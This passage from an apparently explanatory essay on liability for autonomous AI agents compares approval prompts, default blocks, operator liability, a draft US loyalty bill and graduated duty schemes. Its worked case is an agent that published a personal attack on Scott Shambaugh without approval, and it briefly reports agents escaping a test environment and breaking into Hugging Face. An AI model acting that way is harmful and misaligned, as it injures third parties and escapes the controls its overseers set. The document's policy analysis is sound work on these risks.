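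In other cases, a precaution works only if both parties do their part. Buiten and her co-authors give the example of an accident that would cause €1 million of harm. Its probability is 3% if both parties are careful and 5% if either is careless. Carelessness therefore adds two percentage points of risk, or €20,000 of expected harm. To make each party take the full €20,000 into account, a court could charge each of them €400,000 after an accident, because 5% of €400,000 is €20,000. The two payments total €800,000, less than the €1 million of harm. But courts rarely know these probabilities.

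An approval prompt is a precaution that depends on both the maker, who has to write it clearly, and the user, who has to read it. When Robb chose "Allow Always" on a prompt he found easy to overlook, both he and the maker may have fallen short. A default block on risky posts needs much less from the user.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people use the same hosted agent, which publishes 100 posts a year for each of them. One post in 100,000 seriously harms someone else, and the average harm is €20,000. Without any safeguard, 100 harmful posts a year cause €2 million of harm, or €20 per user.

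One safeguard is for users to approve each of their agent's public posts. At 15 seconds a post, this takes each user 25 minutes a year, or €5 if their time is worth €12 an hour. People get tired of prompts, so approval stops only 60% of harmful posts.

The other safeguard is a default block. The maker programs the agent not to publish anything that appears to reveal or allege something about a named private person. The block costs €200,000 a year to maintain, however many people use the agent, and stops 80% of the harmful posts. It also stops one harmless post per user each year, worth €1 to the user.

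| Safeguard | Yearly cost of the safeguard | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Approval by users | €500,000 | €800,000 | €1,300,000 |
| Default block by the maker | €300,000 | €400,000 | €700,000 |
| Both | €800,000 | €160,000 | €960,000 |

The maker can prevent harm at a lower cost than users can here. If users also approve every post and catch 60% of what the block misses, they prevent another €240,000 of harm but spend time worth €500,000. Adding user approval would be worth the cost only if the average harmful post did more than about €42,000 of damage.

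Approval is cheaper than the block when there are fewer than 25,000 users, because the maker pays the same €200,000 to maintain the block however few people use it. At 25,000 users, approval and the block each lead to a total of €325,000. A small volunteer project might therefore leave the precaution to its users, unless it could copy an existing block.

Without liability, neither users nor the maker has a financial reason to act. Users who approve their posts lose €5 worth of time, and the maker loses €200,000 by building the block, while the savings go to people like Jonas.

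The totals also count a euro of convenience for Marta the same as a euro of harm to Jonas, who could reasonably object because he gets nothing from her agent. A court or legislator would also have to guess the most important number in the calculation, because nobody has good figures for how often real agents cause such harm.

### The person in front and the company behind

The Expert Group distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on the use of a technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The owner of a self-driving car, for instance, decides where it goes, while a company keeps updating its maps and software.

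The group proposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for whichever operator has more control over the risk. With a hosted agent, that operator would often be the maker, who chooses the model, the tools and the default settings. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a downloaded model is probably both operators.

However, the group wanted strict liability for technologies that can typically cause significant harm, for example in "non-private environments". This mainly meant vehicles, drones and other objects of a certain weight and speed. Smart home appliances would not normally qualify, and presumably neither would software that can only write, such as an email assistant.

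The group's proposals for other technologies are more useful here. Users would have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. Producers would have to design and describe their products so that users can do this, and build in logs where proportionate. If the logs were missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume that the logs would have supported the victim's case unless the defendant proved otherwise.

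Logs can threaten privacy. The group advised against them for a talking doll because they would record a child's conversations. An agent's full logs would similarly contain everything Jonas wrote to Marta. A record of what the agent published, where, and who approved it would usually be enough and would reveal much less.

In October 2020, the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on claims against operators of AI systems, according to its summary *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable for harm to life, health and property, among other things, according to *Regulating high-risk AI* by the law firm CMS. They would also have needed insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, and could have defended themselves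 by showing they had been careful, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive did not include strict liability for operators.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) suggested a simpler version, in which a single operator is strictly liable for each high-risk system. Victims would not have to work out which of two operators had more control. But this would not help Jonas if "high-risk" means the same as in the AI Act, because that definition probably leaves out most personal assistants.

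### Loyal to the user

Another proposal would give agents a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July. The bill is pending in the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would let people authorise agents to use large online platforms for them and require the platforms to admit those agents on fair terms.

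The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, ignoring the user's reasonable expectations, or causing "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user". A company could not remove these duties through its terms of service.

A duty of loyalty would be valuable for Marta. Kolt explains that nobody can write instructions for every situation, so the duty fills the gaps. It also protects users against makers whose interests differ from theirs. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, worry that technology companies will promote consumer agents that seem to protect people's privacy but gradually give it away.

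Jonas would get less from the bill. The draft's ban on foreseeable harm covers only harm to the user. The user can ask for records of what the agent did and can tell the agent to delete them. Users, platforms and agents may complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the law, but the draft has no complaints procedure for third parties.

The definition of "user data" could help Jonas, because it covers information linked to "a specific person", who need not be the user. Read literally, the duties to keep such data safe and share it only as far as the task requires could cover his message. He would still depend on the commission to act without a formal complaint from him.

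The draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had used a platform's official interface for agents, they would have had to register with the commission. The agent's main duty would then have been loyalty to the operator, which would not have protected Shambaugh.

A loyal agent can be more dangerous to others. If Marta wants to know everything about her neighbour, an agent that follows only her wishes will keep searching. Kolt warns that an agent which serves only its user may ignore the harm to everyone else. The harm can also build up slowly. Pasquale and Carter describe a bank customer who lets an app track her activity in other apps in exchange for a small discount. That may be a reasonable bargain for her, but once enough people accept it, banks can learn a great deal about their customers' lives.

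The bill could fix part of the problem with a small change that prohibits foreseeable harm to anyone and lets anyone the agent harms file a complaint. That change would still not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine identifies as an open question. The question is already a practical one, because on the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

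The bill might also limit when platforms can refuse agents. They could refuse those that "repeatedly" assist fraud or malicious activity, but a single attack on one person might not be enough. However, agents would get no more access than their users have, so a platform could presumably still suspend an account for breaking its ordinary rules. Tech Policy Press noted that the privacy and security protections the draft relies on do not exist yet.

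### Publication, audience and purpose as a dividing rule

Legislators could instead build on the household exemption. A private user would have duties only when their agent publishes to an open audience, acts for a business or organisation, or reaches into other people's space.

Audience is a sensible starting point because a secret usually does more damage the more people learn it. It is also easy to check in software. Before an agent publishes a post, the publishing tool can check whether the page is public and, if so, ask the user for approval, which is much simpler than judging whether the post is defamatory. Purpose is harder to check automatically because software can't reliably tell whether Marta is organising a dinner for friends or for her sports club.

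The biggest weakness is how abruptly the duties change between a post to 12 friends and the same post on a public profile. The GDPR gives Marta no reason to be careful with the first, and its requirements for the second are heavy for one person.

The audience test also works badly when the agent picks the audience, as it may if Marta only says "let people know". If the law also required an approval step, Marta would have to choose the audience herself, which would largely solve this problem.

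A message can do the worst harm even when it reaches very few people. If an agent tells a violent man his former partner's new address, only he receives the message, but she could be in far more danger than if the agent had insulted her on a public page. A rule that set users' duties by audience size would give the user the fewest duties in such a case.

Adding duties for users also doesn't help victims when the user has no money or can't be found.

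Finally, these criteria determine only whether the user has duties. They give the same answer whether Marta subscribes to a large company's agent or assembles one at home, although the companies involved have very different powers to prevent harm in the two cases. The criteria help decide when an agent should stop and ask, but another rule is needed to divide the cost when it fails to do so.

### Duties that rise by degrees

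*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The paper is about regulated businesses, but its reasoning also applies to private users. Developers know where their models are likely to fail and users know what they want the models to do, but neither knows both.

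Reed and colleagues also distinguish between choosing a goal, which the user still does, and choosing the means, which the user leaves to the agent. This suggests that a user's duties could increase with the size of the audience they allow the agent to reach, and a developer's duties with how much the agent does without asking. The table shows one possible version of these two scales.

| Level | User's duties, by audience | Developer's duties, by autonomy |
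|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the user sees the result: choose a suitable agent and keep it updated | The agent only writes drafts: keep the data secure |
| 2 | A few known people: correct mistakes when someone complains | The agent acts after approval: show the exact text, the audience and anyone named in it |
| 3 | A large closed group: also approve posts with sensitive facts about others | The agent acts alone on set tasks: also block risky posts by default, log actions and provide a way to stop it |
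| 4 | Anyone: also approve every post about a named person, be reachable and quickly remove harmful posts | The agent sets its own tasks and runs continuously: also monitor for harm and pay for it without proof of fault |

The user's level can differ from the developer's. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then posts it publicly is at level 4, while the developer is at level 1. If Marta's agent goes through her mail unprompted but reports only to her, she is at level 1 and the developer is at level 3. Sensitive information could raise the user's level regardless of the audience, which would partly address harm in small groups.

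The scheme also has to account for who made the agent autonomous. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a manufacturer who invests in a system's autonomy and a human user who operates it. But users often choose the level of autonomy themselves. A user who knowingly switches off approval should take over some of the developer's duties, but the developer should keep them if the prompt was as easy to overlook as Robb says his was. *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) similarly proposes matching the legal standard for defective products to each side's control over the risk and awareness of it.

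Platforms would need a third scale of duties. A site that only hosts a page could be required to keep contact details for the account holder and handle complaints. A site that promotes posts for profit could also be required to look for obvious risks. A platform that also supplies the agent, as Meta does with Muse, would have the developer's duties too.

Such a scheme would avoid the all-or-nothing result that Chen and colleagues criticise in data protection law, but it would be less predictable. A user can check in a few seconds whether a page is public. It is harder to say when a closed group becomes large, or when an agent starts to set its own tasks.

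Developers would also try to keep their agents on the lower levels. Buiten and her co-authors predict that if fully autonomous products carried stricter liability, producers would stop marketing them as fully autonomous and write long manuals about the user's duty to monitor them. A regulator could respond by looking at what an agent does with its default settings, regardless of the manual.

Strict liability at level 4 might also drive small companies out of business or keep useful agents off the market. It would make little sense to impose it on volunteers who can't control copies of their code.

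Insurance could help compensate victims when the user has no money. The Expert Group thought compulsory insurance was most suitable where harm is frequent or severe and the operator is unlikely to be able to pay. In the invented example, an insurer would need to charge each user about €20 a year without safeguards, or €4 with the default block, plus its own costs. A company that hosts agents could include the premium in its subscription price. Collecting premiums from people who download free software would be much harder, and they are also the hardest to trace. The group suggested compensation funds for victims who have a valid claim but can't collect the money.

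### The attack on Scott Shambaugh under both rules

Under the household criteria, the operator would have duties because the blog was public. If the law also required operators to approve public posts before publication, reading the 1,100 words about a real person would have taken perhaps five minutes, which is very little effort compared with the harm. But the operator controlled the software and could have removed the approval step. The criteria would also place no duties on OpenClaw's makers, the model developers or GitHub.

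Under the graduated scheme, the operator would be at level 4 because anyone could read the blog. They had also told the agent to schedule its own work and respond without asking, so they would take over most of the developer's duties. They would still be the main person responsible, but other parties would have had something to do as well:

- OpenClaw's makers could have supplied a publishing tool that asks before it posts about a named person.
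- The model developers could have trained their models not to write personal attacks.
- GitHub could have kept verified contact details for the account holder and handled Shambaugh's complaint.

If the operator's account is true and they had not planned the attack, the publishing tool might have prevented it. A warning that the agent was about to publish a post about Scott Shambaugh would have been hard to mistake for a routine update. But the operator had told the agent not to ask about comments, so they might have switched the warning off in the first week. If they secretly ordered the attack, an approval step would have made no difference. GitHub's contact details would have helped Shambaugh in either case.
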